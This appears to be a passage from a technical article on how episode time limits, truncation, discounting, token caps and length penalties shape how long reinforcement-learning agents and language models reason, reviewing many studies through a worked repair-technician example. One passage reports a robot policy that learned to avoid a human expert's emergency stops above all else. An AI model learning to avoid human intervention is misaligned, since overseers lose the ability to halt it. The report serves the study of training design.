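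The apparent risk of termination also depends on what the agent does. An agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode experiences a 1/T chance of termination there. An agent that always leaves at once experiences no risk in that state, because it is somewhere else when the episode is cut off. Each change in behaviour changes where the risk appears, which makes old experience misleading.

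Errors can spread further, as they did when Pardo and colleagues gave agents three steps in a small gridworld to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and standing still lost nothing. The time-aware agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stand still. The agent that couldn't see the time left always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. Under the researchers' formula for its values, it would value a cell four moves from the larger goal at about 12, although that goal can't be reached from there in three steps. With partial-episode bootstrapping, which treats the task as having no time limit, the agent headed for the 50-point goal from everywhere.

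### Jumping, overtaking and hopping

The Last Moment problem is the simplest case in which an agent needs a clock to act well. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it is stuck there and loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan, which a time-aware agent can learn, is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, earning 1. Pardo and colleagues say that without a clock the best feasible policy is never to jump. That is true for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode, an agent that jumps with probability one half at each step averages 0.25.

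In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver is nine slots from an exit and earns 1 for reaching it. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. A driver one slot from the exit with one step left should overtake. With two steps left, it is slightly better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to its position and the remaining time. Agents without a clock settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous actions, which varied with the random seed used to start training.

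Pardo and colleagues also trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In several tasks, the agents that couldn't see the clock at first did as well as those that could, but then stopped improving. As a robot gets better at staying upright, it reaches the time limit more often, so it encounters more of these contradictory endings. Without discounting, many of the agents that couldn't see the clock did far worse.

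Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. A time-aware Hopper trained with a 300-step limit hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward just before time ran out. The fall would have ended the episode, but the time limit ended it first. A Hopper trained without discounting or a clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling.

The final lunge is right if only 300 steps count, but disastrous if the robot is supposed to keep going. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The method clearly beat standard PPO on both Hopper and a two-legged walker in the main comparison, which used 300-step training episodes and million-step tests. It also outperformed standard PPO at pushing a cube to a series of targets, with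 50 steps in training and 1,000 in testing.

Pardo and colleagues note that many agents still do fairly well without seeing the clock, because the time limit is so long that they rarely reach it or because something they observe indicates the time.

### Termination and truncation in current software

Current libraries call the end of an episode "termination" if it is part of the task and "truncation" if it is imposed from outside. These terms can be confusing because a time limit counts as termination when it is part of the task. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the documentation for the widely used Gymnasium library, therefore requires the agent to observe the remaining time in such tasks.

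Older versions of the library returned a single signal, "done", for both termination and truncation. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is a well-known algorithm that bootstraps.) The developers replaced "done" with two separate signals and made the change break old code so that users would notice.

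Treating truncation as termination can change behaviour drastically. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could halt a robot with an emergency stop. When the researchers treated each stop as termination, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the added reward set to zero, because a stop cut off all later reward and that loss outweighed everything else. The researchers switched to treating stops as truncation.

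Designers still have to decide whether to treat a task as time-limited or unlimited. Isaac Lab, a library for training simulated robots, has a setting for this that defaults to unlimited (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.direct_rl_env_cfg*). *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for reinforcement learning, also distinguishes both kinds of ending from the edge of a batch of collected steps, which does not end the episode. Such batches can be much shorter than an episode. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on a cube-stacking task with 100-step episodes reached a final reward at least as high with batches of 8 to 16 steps as with long ones, in a half to a third of the time.

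An agent that can see the clock risks memorising a sequence of actions tied to particular moments. SB3 Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* includes a test mode that freezes the clock to detect this. A clock can also let one policy run at several speeds. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes robot controllers by Jia and Chen that take the remaining time as input, so a user can change the controllers' speed after training.

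### What this implies for thinking

Pardo and colleagues studied physical actions, and none of their agents could choose to think. Applying their results to thinking is therefore an inference that treats thinking as another action, which takes a tick and changes nothing outside the agent.

Suppose the technician now works through a queue of repairs that closes after a fixed number of ticks, and an unfinished repair earns nothing. Each repair again takes D = 4 ticks plus any diagnosis, and succeeds half the time without diagnosis. The faults are now harder to find, so each tick of diagnosis removes 30% of the remaining chance of failure, down from 40%. The chances of success after zero, one, two and three ticks of diagnosis are 0.50, 0.65, 0.755 and 0.829.

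| Horizon | Best plan | Total thought | Expected repairs | Best alternative with a different number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | two jobs, no thought | 0 | 1.00 | one job: 0.88 |
| 11 | two jobs, with 1 and 2 ticks | 3 | 1.41 | one job: 0.96 |
| 12 | two jobs, with 2 ticks each | 4 | 1.51 | three jobs: 1.50 |
| 13 | three jobs, 1 tick on one of them | 1 | 1.65 | two jobs: 1.58 |

A longer episode can call for less thinking. The technician thinks more as the horizon grows from 8 to 12, but at 13 the best amount of thought drops from four ticks to one. At the shorter horizons, the extra thought uses time that is too short for another job. Once a third job fits comfortably, it is worth more than the extra diagnosis. With the original 40%, the drop comes one tick later, at a horizon of 14.

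To follow the best plan when the limit is 13, the technician must think for one tick on one job and not at all on the other two. The technician can do this with a clock, or by remembering that the spare tick has been used. A technician who has neither, and gives every job the same amount of thought, earns 1.50 with no thought, 1.30 with one tick and 1.51 with two. The best of these is about 8% below the 1.65 available with a clock. Thinking for one tick on each job with a probability of about 15% does slightly better, earning roughly 1.53.

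In an endless queue, by contrast, the best policy is to think for one tick on every job, which averages 0.13 repairs per tick. That policy averages only 1.30 repairs in total if the queue closes after 13 ticks, because the last three ticks go into a job that never gets finished. Partial-episode bootstrapping should teach the endless-queue policy unless heavy discounting interferes, so it matters a great deal whether the trainer meant the limit as part of the task.

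A hidden limit could also distort what the agent learns about thinking. If the technician always spends two ticks on diagnosis, the third job begins at tick 13, and the cut-off always falls on that job's first tick of thought. One in three diagnoses appears to end the episode, while repair work never appears to. If the technician never diagnoses, the cut-off falls on repair work instead. An agent that spends most of its time thinking will usually be thinking when time runs out, so it may learn that thinking is riskier than it is.

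When the limit is only a convenience, bootstrapping should remove this distortion by crediting a half-finished thought with what it would have led to. But this works only if the value estimate takes that thought into account. If the estimate is based only on the state of the outside world, a machine the agent has half diagnosed gets the same value as one it hasn't started on, and the partial diagnosis earns no credit.

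Bootstrapping also cannot supply a value for something the agent has never experienced. A hopping gait repeats, so step 10,000 looks much like step 100, and 200 steps were enough to learn from. But if a plan took 500 ticks of thought to produce a reward, a 200-tick episode would always end first, and the agent could not learn that the plan was worth starting.

### Step limits on language-model agents

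Language-model agents come closer to a direct test, because they can write out reasoning before each action and trainers usually limit how many actions they take. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), researchers trained web-browsing agents only on their successful runs, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The 5-step agent learned quickly but often stopped too early, even in tests that allowed it far more steps.

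In a larger experiment, training with a fixed limit of 10 steps gave a 59.1% success rate, while a fixed limit of 30 gave 45.2%, below the untrained model's 55.8%. The agent trained with the 30-step limit came to explore aimlessly. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training gave the highest success rate, 64.8%. The resulting agent took more steps than the one held to 10 and wrote much less reasoning before each step.

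This fits the idea that agents shift effort to whatever a limit doesn't count. Reasoning within a step didn't count toward the step limit, so an agent short of steps had good reason to think harder about each one. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The growing limit also changed which strategies the agent encountered, and reasoning per action became slightly shorter during training in the smaller fixed-limit runs too.

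Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found a clearer shift of this kind, though in actions rather than thought. Their agents completed tasks by writing code that called apps, and saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Another agent saw the same budget but earned reward for success even if it overspent, and it made about one call per step at every budget. An agent learns to use a clock only if running out of time affects its reward. Running out of time always affected reward in Pardo's tasks, because reward stopped at the limit.

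Many language-model agents train without seeing their episode limit. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. Mini-o3, an earlier such agent, scored 48.0% on a hard test with 32 turns but 26.5% with four, often because it was still requesting another region when the run ended. The AdaTurn agent, which is shown its limit, scored 48.1% with 32 turns and 39.0% with four. Its training also varied the limit and taught it to answer when the turns ran out, so the gain isn't due to the visible limit alone.

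Trainers don't usually apply partial-episode bootstrapping to runs that hit the limit, because the algorithms often used here compare whole runs on the same task and keep no value estimate to stand in for the rewards after the cutoff. According to Liang and colleagues, one earlier agent's training treated cut-off runs as wrong answers, which discourages long investigation, while Mini-o3's training ignored them, so it learned nothing about stopping in time. The method in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) excludes cut-off runs from the update but still counts them in the group average it uses to judge the other runs. AdaTurn instead goes back to the last turn, tells the agent that it must answer now, and trains on that answer.

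Even when the agent can see the limit and the limit affects reward, stopping the run there may not be the best way to teach the agent to stay within it. Lamb and colleagues compared hard cut-offs with letting the run continue and giving zero reward for overspending. Both methods reward the same outcome, success within the budget. But agents trained with hard cut-offs fell an average of 7.6 percentage points short of the best method at each budget across the experiments, while those allowed to overrun fell 3.3 points short. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the overrun is useful for learning because the algorithm can discourage the actions taken after the budget was gone.

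The limit can also adapt to the agent. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that success levelled off once the training limit passed a number of steps that depended on the task. Its method repeatedly resets the limit to slightly above the 90th percentile length of recent successful runs. This gave the best success rates in the paper's comparisons and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. But no successful run can be longer than the current limit, so the limit can grow only through the small added margin. A strategy that needs many more steps before it succeeds at all could stay out of reach, and the record of successful runs would not show that it existed.

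## How discounting delayed reward shortens thinking

Discounting reduces the value of a reward with each step of delay, whereas an episode limit doesn't reduce reward until the agent reaches it. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 that arrives after k steps counts as γ^k. A reward ten steps away therefore counts as 0.35 with γ = 0.9 and as 0.90 with γ = 0.99. Another step of thought is worth taking only if it raises the expected reward by more than the extra delay lowers its discounted value.

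### The same as a constant chance of interruption

The same behaviour is best whether rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step or keep their full value but the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. In the second case, the agent collects a reward k steps away only if the episode lasts that long, which happens with probability γ^k, so the expected reward equals the discounted reward. A technician with γ = 0.9 should act like one who doesn't mind waiting but whose customer has a 10% chance of leaving on every tick.

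Discounting is thus equivalent to a random deadline whose risk never changes, the case in which Frazier and Yu's best threshold stays flat. So discounting alone gives the agent no reason to track elapsed time or to hurry as a decision drags on, unless the questions vary in difficulty. Conversely, a time limit the agent can't see can act like discounting. Pardo's analysis implies that an agent with a hidden ten-step limit settles on v = 1 + 0.9v, which is also the equation for an agent with γ = 0.9 and no limit.

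The average number of steps before the interruption is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. A reward's value falls gradually with delay. At the effective horizon, the reward is still worth a little over a third of its original value, and at five times that delay it is worth less than 1%.

Discounting also shrinks delayed losses, so an agent that expects a loss has a reason to put it off, as Esmaily's agent did by never answering.

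### One repair, or a stream of them

How much thinking a given γ allows depends on what comes after the decision. In the earlier example of the technician with the harder faults, each tick of diagnosis removes 30% of the remaining chance of failure, and D = 4. The chance of success after t ticks is p(t).

If there is only one job, the plan is worth γ^(t+D) · p(t). The factor γ^D is the same for every plan, so the technician can ignore it and maximise γ^t · p(t). If there is an endless stream of jobs, finishing one brings its reward plus the start of the next, so the value V of the stream satisfies V = γ^(t+D) · (p(t) + V). Solving for V gives

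V = γ^(t+D) · p(t) / (1 − γ^(t+D)).

| Ticks of thought | Chance of success | One job, γ = 0.9 | One job, γ = 0.99 | Endless jobs, γ = 0.9 | Endless jobs, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.954** | 12.19 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.937 | **12.61** |
| 2 | 0.755 | **0.612** | 0.740 | 0.856 | 12.15 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.604 | 0.804 | 0.760 | 11.37 |
| 8 | 0.971 | 0.418 | **0.896** | 0.382 | 7.58 |
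| 9 | 0.980 | 0.380 | 0.895 | 0.334 | 7.02 |

With one job, the best thinking time is two ticks for γ = 0.9, eight for γ = 0.99 and 15 for γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With endless jobs, the technician should not think at all when γ = 0.9. Once γ passes about 0.93, one tick is best, however close γ comes to 1. One tick also gives the highest reward rate.

A single rule covers both cases. Acting now is worth γ^D · (p(t) + V), and acting one tick later is worth γ^(D+1) · (p(t+1) + V), where V is the value of whatever follows the job. The extra tick pays if its gain, p(t+1) − p(t), is greater than

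(1 − γ) · (p(t+1) + V).

This expression is the discounted reward the agent loses by thinking for one more tick. With one job, V is zero, so the loss is never more than 1 − γ and approaches zero as γ approaches 1. With endless jobs, V grows as γ approaches 1 because more of the future counts, and (1 − γ) · V approaches the average reward per tick. The loss then approaches what the agent would otherwise earn on average in that tick. At γ = 0.99 the loss with endless jobs is about 0.13, so the first tick of thinking, which adds 0.150, is worth taking and the second, which adds 0.105, is not.

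So a trainer can't predict from γ alone how long an agent will think. If the technician learned on isolated jobs with γ = 0.99 and kept the same habit in a queue, spending eight ticks on diagnosis per job would yield 0.081 repairs per tick, 38% less than spending one tick would. Discounting too heavily in the queue does much less damage in this example, since a technician trained with γ = 0.9 would skip diagnosis altogether and lose only 4%.

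### Thinking for k steps has to count as k steps

All of this assumes that time spent thinking counts towards the discount. Software can easily get this wrong, because choosing to think for four steps is one decision that lasts four steps.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained agents for games that keep moving while the agent plans. A small network, the gate, chooses how many frames, k, the planner gets before its move takes effect. The value of the current state s is then

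V(s) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(k−1)·r₍k−1₎ + γ^k · V(s′),

where the r terms are the rewards during those k frames and s′ is the state at the end. The formula averages over the gate's choices of k. In Pac-Man and Tetris the gate chose between one and four frames, with γ = 0.99.

At that setting, a reward of 1 that comes after four frames should count as 0.99⁴ = 0.961. If the software treats the whole decision as one step, the reward counts as 0.99, about 3% too much. A one-frame decision gets the right discount either way. The mistake therefore makes long thinking look better than it is if the agent expects positive reward afterwards.

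Muppidi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their appendix. They correctly note that leaving out the correction understates the discount on long decisions, but then write that this favours many short decisions over fewer long ones. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake reward points scored, so the future value should usually be positive and the bias should favour long thinking. Their conclusion would hold for an agent expecting losses, since a loss of 0.99 is worse than a loss of 0.961. This looks like a slip only in the explanation, since the training itself used γ^k.

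The 3% understates the problem, because the error repeats at every decision. Suppose an endless game gives a reward of 1 per frame whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. An agent that always thinks for four frames and counts them as one step collects about 3.94 per decision and values the game at 394. The error is worse for the technician. If each job in the endless stream counts as one step, its length drops out of the calculation and V becomes γ · p(t)/(1 − γ). This value grows with every further tick of diagnosis, so by this calculation the technician should never stop diagnosing.

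The exponent on the discount factor γ should be the time that passes in the world, which may differ from the time the computer spends calculating. When Muppidi and colleagues ran the game and the planner on separate chips, a planned move took effect after k frames even if the search finished early. γ^k therefore remained the right discount as long as the search met its deadline.

### A discount on reasoning tokens

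The natural unit of thinking time for a language model is the token, a word or piece of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that trainers commonly set γ to 1 because every response has a finite length. With γ at 1 and a reward that depends only on correctness, a correct answer receives the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount to shorten the reasoning. Their reward for a response is

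R = γ^K · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The tokens of the final answer don't count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes dropped the tags that the answer checker needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

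Their theory concerns values of γ very close to 1. Let p be the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of correct responses. The discounted reward is then approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that for γ close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses. If γ is too low, a less accurate policy can score higher by answering sooner. A policy that always succeeds on step 3 is worth γ², and one that succeeds with probability p on step 2 is worth p·γ, so the second is worth more whenever p is greater than γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time on step 2 is worth more than one that always succeeds on step 3.

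The paper gives an explicit bound on how close γ must be to 1, but it is far too strict to use. For a toy problem with three states, deterministic moves and a reward of 0 or 1, it requires 1 − γ to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish from zero. A language model has far more states, one for every possible sequence of tokens. The bound therefore shows that a safe discount exists but doesn't help anyone choose one. In practice, the researchers lowered γ from 1 for as long as accuracy on the training problems held up.

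The theorem also doesn't determine how much reasoning such a discount would remove. The discount removes tokens that contribute nothing to accuracy. But if every extra tick raises the chance of success, as it does for the technician, the most accurate policy uses all the available time. Any γ that makes the technician stop sooner reduces accuracy, and γ = 0.99 loses the last 2.9%. Whether discounting can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy therefore depends on how much of the reasoning was useless to begin with.

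Much of the text these models wrote when trained without a discount was apparently unnecessary. With a discount, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B wrote responses that were 13 to 22% shorter on two standard maths tests, and their accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, wrote 14 to 43% less on four harder tests, where accuracy changed by anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 10.

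The gains are somewhat uncertain because several of the tests are small. Qwen2.5 14B's rise from 10.00% to 10.67% on the AIME 2025 competition was one more correct answer in 150 attempts. For each model, the researchers also reported the discount that gave the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy, so accuracy matched partly because of how they chose the discount. Accuracy also held up on test problems, which is more informative. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

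Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model trained with a discount can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model. Their training algorithm, GRPO, may add to the risk. In its usual form, it samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. If a group consists of two correct answers, of 100 and 200 tokens, and γ = 0.9999, their rewards of 0.990 and 0.980 become scores of +1 and −1. One right and one wrong answer would get the same scores without a discount. On questions the model always gets right, the pressure to be brief can therefore be as strong as the pressure to be correct on other questions, however close γ is to 1. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that training maximises the plain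 discounted reward.

In these experiments, each discount factor produced a separate model with its own fixed degree of brevity. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible", so that a user could choose among them.

### When the horizon is shorter than the reasoning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that a discount can also change how a model reasons. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to write long reasoning from another model's examples and trained it further with PPO. One reward depended on correctness and length, and a separate penalty discouraged repetition, each with its own discount factor. The table shows accuracy in per cent for different discount factors on the correctness reward,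 with the repetition penalty's factor held at 0.99.

| γ for correctness | Effective horizon (tokens) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before this training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With γ = 0.99, training left the model worse than it started on all four tests. With 0.999, it was worse on three.

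As the discount factor γ fell, the model used the word "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was switching approach. In one extract, it considered a property of a function, switched to looking for roots, then wrote that this seemed complicated and that there might be a better way. They suggest that too few of the tokens before a correct answer received any reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps. This is plausible, because a useful step 2,000 tokens before the answer keeps 14% of the reward when γ = 0.999 but only about two billionths when γ = 0.99.

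This doesn't contradict the results of Ayoub and colleagues, who rejected any γ that hurt training accuracy and whose models mostly wrote a few hundred tokens. The two studies also assigned credit differently. Ayoub's method discounts the score of the whole response, and GRPO then gives every token the same credit. In Yeo's training, tokens close to the answer got nearly full credit and early ones almost none, so learning concentrated on the end of the response. Neither study compared the two methods at the same γ, so it isn't clear how much of the impatience comes from this difference.

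Yeo and colleagues also found that a higher γ strengthened the penalty for exceeding the length limit. A heavily discounted penalty has little influence on decisions made long before it, so discounting can weaken the pressure to finish within the limit. But the repetition penalty worked better with some discounting, since the repeated tokens are right next to it.

The same considerations apply when reward is discounted per turn. In *GEM* (2025), a set of training environments for language-model agents, a small Qwen3 model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lowering γ reduced the number of guesses towards about 5.6, which the paper takes as the optimum for repeatedly halving the range. An agent that plays well finishes this task in a few turns, so even a short horizon covers it. *Back to the Definition* (2026) found that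 higher values generally worked better on simulated household tasks and online shopping. As γ went from 0.8 to 0.99, scores rose from 95.6 to 96.9 on the household tasks and from 76.3 to 81.0 on shopping. The paper attributes the lower scores to too little of the final reward reaching the first steps when γ is low. A discount applied only once per turn would also not penalize longer reasoning within a turn.

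### Why not simply subtract a penalty for each token?

Ayoub and colleagues treat discounting as equivalent, in their setting, to subtracting a small penalty from the reward for every token. The two are nearly equivalent for short correct answers. A correct answer after 100 tokens earns 0.905 with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, and 0.900 with a penalty of 0.001 per token.

The discount and the penalty treat long or failed attempts differently. After 3,000 tokens, a correct answer still earns 0.05 under the discount but −2 under the penalty, so under the penalty the model would have done better to give a wrong answer at once. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues against penalties mainly because the model may learn to stop early to avoid the accumulating penalty and never discover that solving the problem earns a reward. A penalty must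 also be large enough to matter but small enough not to outweigh the reward for a correct answer, and problems differ so much in length that one value is unlikely to suit them all. Under a discount, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one if wrong answers earn zero.

A drawback of discounting is that it gives the model no reason to give up on a problem it can't solve, since a wrong answer earns zero after ten tokens or ten thousand. A length penalty does give it a reason. If the trainer gives wrong answers a negative reward, discounting even favors longer wrong answers, because the negative reward shrinks the later it arrives.

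Fatemi and colleagues object instead that discounting shortens the horizon. If a problem needs more reasoning than the horizon allows, the model may fail to learn that the correct answer is worth reaching. Yeo's results fit this well. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend leaving γ at 1 and lowering another PPO setting, λ, which controls how far back the algorithm passes each error in its estimates of future reward. They derive that when λ is below 1, averaging the training loss over a response's length favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

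Lowering λ also weakens the direct signal from the final answer to early tokens, but good value estimates can compensate by rising as soon as the model takes a promising step. They can't compensate for a γ below 1, because even perfect estimates then assign little value to a distant reward. The recommendation therefore depends on how good the estimates are.

Fatemi and colleagues got much shorter reasoning from further PPO training on eight maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while its scores fell 1 to 3 points on three maths tests and rose 12.5 points on a science test. But their main experiments didn't compare a lower λ with a discount, and they attribute much of the shortening to choosing problems the model could sometimes solve. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) provides evidence against lowering λ, since its training was more stable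 and reached better final performance with λ = 1 than with 0.95. It also reports that setting γ to 1 made a significant difference when scaling up.

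## Token caps and length penalties in training language models

Even trainers who leave γ at 1 have to set a token cap, a hard limit on the length of each response, because memory and computing time are finite. Like the time limit on Pardo's robots, the cap is often only a convenience, but it can still change how long the model learns to reason.

### What happens at the cap

A reasoning model usually trains on questions with known answers, such as maths problems. It writes a group of responses to each question, often 16, each with reasoning and then a final answer. A program scores each final answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the training algorithm GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the model learns to write whatever reasoning tends to end in a right answer.

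A response that reaches the cap is cut off before it gives a final answer, so it normally earns 0. Suppose a model always solves a problem, but takes 3,000 tokens in half its attempts and 5,000 in the other half. With a cap of 4,000, GRPO gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, as if the long ones had been wrong. With a cap of 6,000, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

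The cap is a deadline counted in tokens. A model can't predict exactly how long a solution will be, so aiming below the cap lowers the risk of running over. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded the 3,072-token cap at the start of training, and that share fell as the model adapted.

A very tight cap removes much of what the model could learn from. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 4,000 tokens. At first, the model scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half the questions, mostly because every attempt exceeded the cap. GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same question, so these questions taught the model almost nothing, and it learned mainly from questions it could already solve briefly. In one run, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. When the researchers replaced every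 question on which all attempts scored the same, responses first got shorter and then grew back towards the cap.

With a loose cap, responses can grow longer during training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's responses kept getting longer even on simple questions it already answered correctly. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added little reward.

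### Leaving cut-off answers out

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that scoring a response zero for exceeding the token cap can punish sound reasoning just for being long. It leaves cut-off responses out of the training update instead, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 30% to 36%.

Leaving unfinished responses out of training also removes the pressure to finish, as it did for Mini-o3. Unlike partial-episode bootstrapping, this method gives them no credit, so a model that never finishes a certain kind of problem learns nothing from problems of that kind.

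Leaving cut-off responses out of training makes responses longer, but its effect on accuracy is unclear. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code and varied the share of cut-off responses they left out. The larger the share, the faster responses grew and the closer they came to the cap. Leaving out all cut-off responses made accuracy rise quickly and then fall. Leaving out a random share of the non-repetitive ones worked better. In *VL Norm* (2025), which used a number puzzle, leaving out cut-off responses led to the longest responses and had no benefit.

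*DAPO* also adds a length penalty that starts before the cap. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at the cap of 20,480. A right answer normally gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer after 18,432 tokens gets 0.5. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%, but *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the gain might differ in another order. In *VL Norm*, the same kind of penalty produced the shortest responses and again didn't help.

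A trainer can also make the model answer when it runs out of tokens, as AdaTurn does when the model runs out of turns. According to *Budget Internalization* (2026), ordinary training with an 8,000-token cap raised accuracy within that budget but lowered it when the model later had 64,000 tokens. Forcing an answer at the cap nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but it also eliminated the gain within 8,000.

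### A cap, a price or an average

A cap limits each response separately. A trainer can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every token, or limit only the average length and let the penalty adjust until the model meets that limit.

We can compare the three by giving the technician two equally common jobs and no queue. The standard job is the one from the discounting examples, with a success rate of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7^k after k ticks of diagnosis. The harder job has a success rate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.85^k, which starts at 10%, and each tick removes 15% of the remaining chance of failure.

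| Rule | Standard job | Harder job | Average ticks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 4 ticks | 4 ticks, 88.0% | 4 ticks, 53.0% | 4 | 70.5% |
| Price of 0.05 per tick | 4 ticks, 88.0% | 7 ticks, 71.1% | 5.5 | 79.6% |
| Average of 4 ticks | 3 ticks, 82.9% | 5 ticks, 60.1% | 4 | 71.5% |

With a penalty of 0.05 per tick, the technician keeps diagnosing as long as the next tick adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of success. On the standard job, the fourth tick adds 5.1 points and the fifth adds 3.6, so the technician stops after four. On the harder job, the seventh tick still adds 5.1. A cap of four with no penalty gives both jobs four ticks, although a fifth tick would add twice as much on the harder job as on the standard one. To keep the average at four without a cap, the penalty has to be about 0.065. The technician then spends three ticks on the standard job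 and five on the harder one, and succeeds slightly more often than under the cap in the same total time.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example of a fixed length penalty that was too high. A one-billion-parameter model lost 0.005 of reward for each token it wrote on grade-school maths. Within 50 training steps, its responses shrank from 78 tokens to 29 and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose, from about 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

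A single length penalty or cap rarely suits every question. *The Halt Vector* (2026) analysed 3,000 problems and found that correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single limit left about 52% of the problems without a usable learning signal, compared with about 1% when each problem had its own limit. But in training, a uniform penalty did better than any of the separate limits, and none of them shortened responses much. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty for right answers on problems the model rarely solves, but always applies the full penalty when a response hits the cap.

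### ThinkPrune and LACONIC

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used only a cap, which they tightened in stages. They took models that already wrote long reasoning and trained them further on 2,470 competition problems, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. The prompt stated the limit. At each stage they kept the version with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on older AIME problems.

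Tightening the limit in stages generally worked better than starting at 2,000 tokens. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, averaged 63.2% on four tests after staged tightening and 61.7% after starting at 2,000, with responses of similar length. Stages didn't help the much larger QwQ-32B. Its accuracy on AIME held up fairly well as its responses shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, but dropped sharply as they got shorter still.

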